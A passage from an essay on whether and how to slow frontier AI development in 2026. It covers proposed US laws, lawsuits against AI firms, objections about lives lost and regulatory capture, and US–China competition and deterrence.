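A company can abandon any of these measures when it likes. VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were "no new laws, no real enforcement". California already had a law that makes the largest developers publish how they manage serious risks, but disclosure does not limit what they build. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic wrote one document to satisfy that law and keeps another as its real policy.

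Besides the waiting period, the law that Amodei outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* explains that regulators could also block the training or use of models above certain capability levels if their safeguards had not kept up. That would add the penalty missing from the first payoff table. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections has made safety legislation more likely.

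Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. Their bill would punish companies with a "corporate death penalty" and individuals with up to 20 years in prison, according to 龙玥, in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*. Claims Journal reported in November 2026 that Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite statements by the companies' own leaders about the danger to humanity. A court order would bind the five companies even without their agreement, but it would not apply to developers in China, and no court has issued one.

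As of early December 2026, the United States has many promises to slow AI and several proposals for binding limits, but no law that controls how fast it is developed. People may still be able to slow AI, since governments have grounded aircraft and withdrawn drugs against the wishes of the companies that made them. Governments have not yet tried anything similar with frontier AI, and the longer they wait, the more they would lose by cutting back.

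### The case against slowing down

Delaying AI can also lead to deaths that it would have prevented. Amodei often mentions his father, who died of hepatitis C a few years before a drug raised the cure rate from about 40% to 95%. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 6 million more deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a one-year delay would still save more lives on average if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. That reduction should seem small to anyone who accepts even the lower expert estimates of the risk. But the delay might not reduce the risk at all if researchers waste it or someone more reckless takes the lead.

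Slowing down could also concentrate power. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that audits and evaluators are fixed costs. A giant with one family of models can absorb them, he argues, but the makers of many small custom models can't. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while a company with $50 million would spend 40%.

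The objection is right about fixed costs, but legislators can exempt small developers. A framework that Anthropic published in June would apply only to developers that use very large amounts of computing power and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The start-up with $50 million would probably be exempt. Exempting small developers would be risky, however, if small models become capable of serious harm.

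When Sacks made the same charge in 2025, Albergotti judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Anthropic's leaders were sincere. They probably are, but sincere people can still write rules that protect their own position. A government able to block any model could also favour the companies it liked. Those worries are good reasons to have independent regulators and courts that can overrule them, but weaker reasons to have no limits, since an unrestricted race may also leave one or two companies far ahead.

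The hardest objection to slowing AI is that rivals may not stop. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. But Chinese developers progress partly by learning from American models, so an American slowdown would slow them too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American models so closely. Limiting American companies' computing power would shrink that lead but probably not eliminate it.

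If the United States leads China by several months, it can slow down for several months without falling behind. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and that a slowdown that long would require a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and would resume only if negotiations failed. Such a pause might persuade Beijing to agree, or it might let Chinese companies catch up during the negotiations.

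Hendrycks and colleagues instead expect rivals to restrain each other through threats. They argue that a country trying to dominate the world through AI would provoke others to sabotage its data centres, by hacking or even bombing, and that fear of this could deter it. Deterrence does not rely on anyone's promises, but each country must know what the others are building, and a mistaken attack could start a war.

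Talks between the two governments have not gone nearly as far as either plan. In September 2026 they agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that after Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, while according to China's account, AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, and neither government has offered to let the other inspect its data centres.
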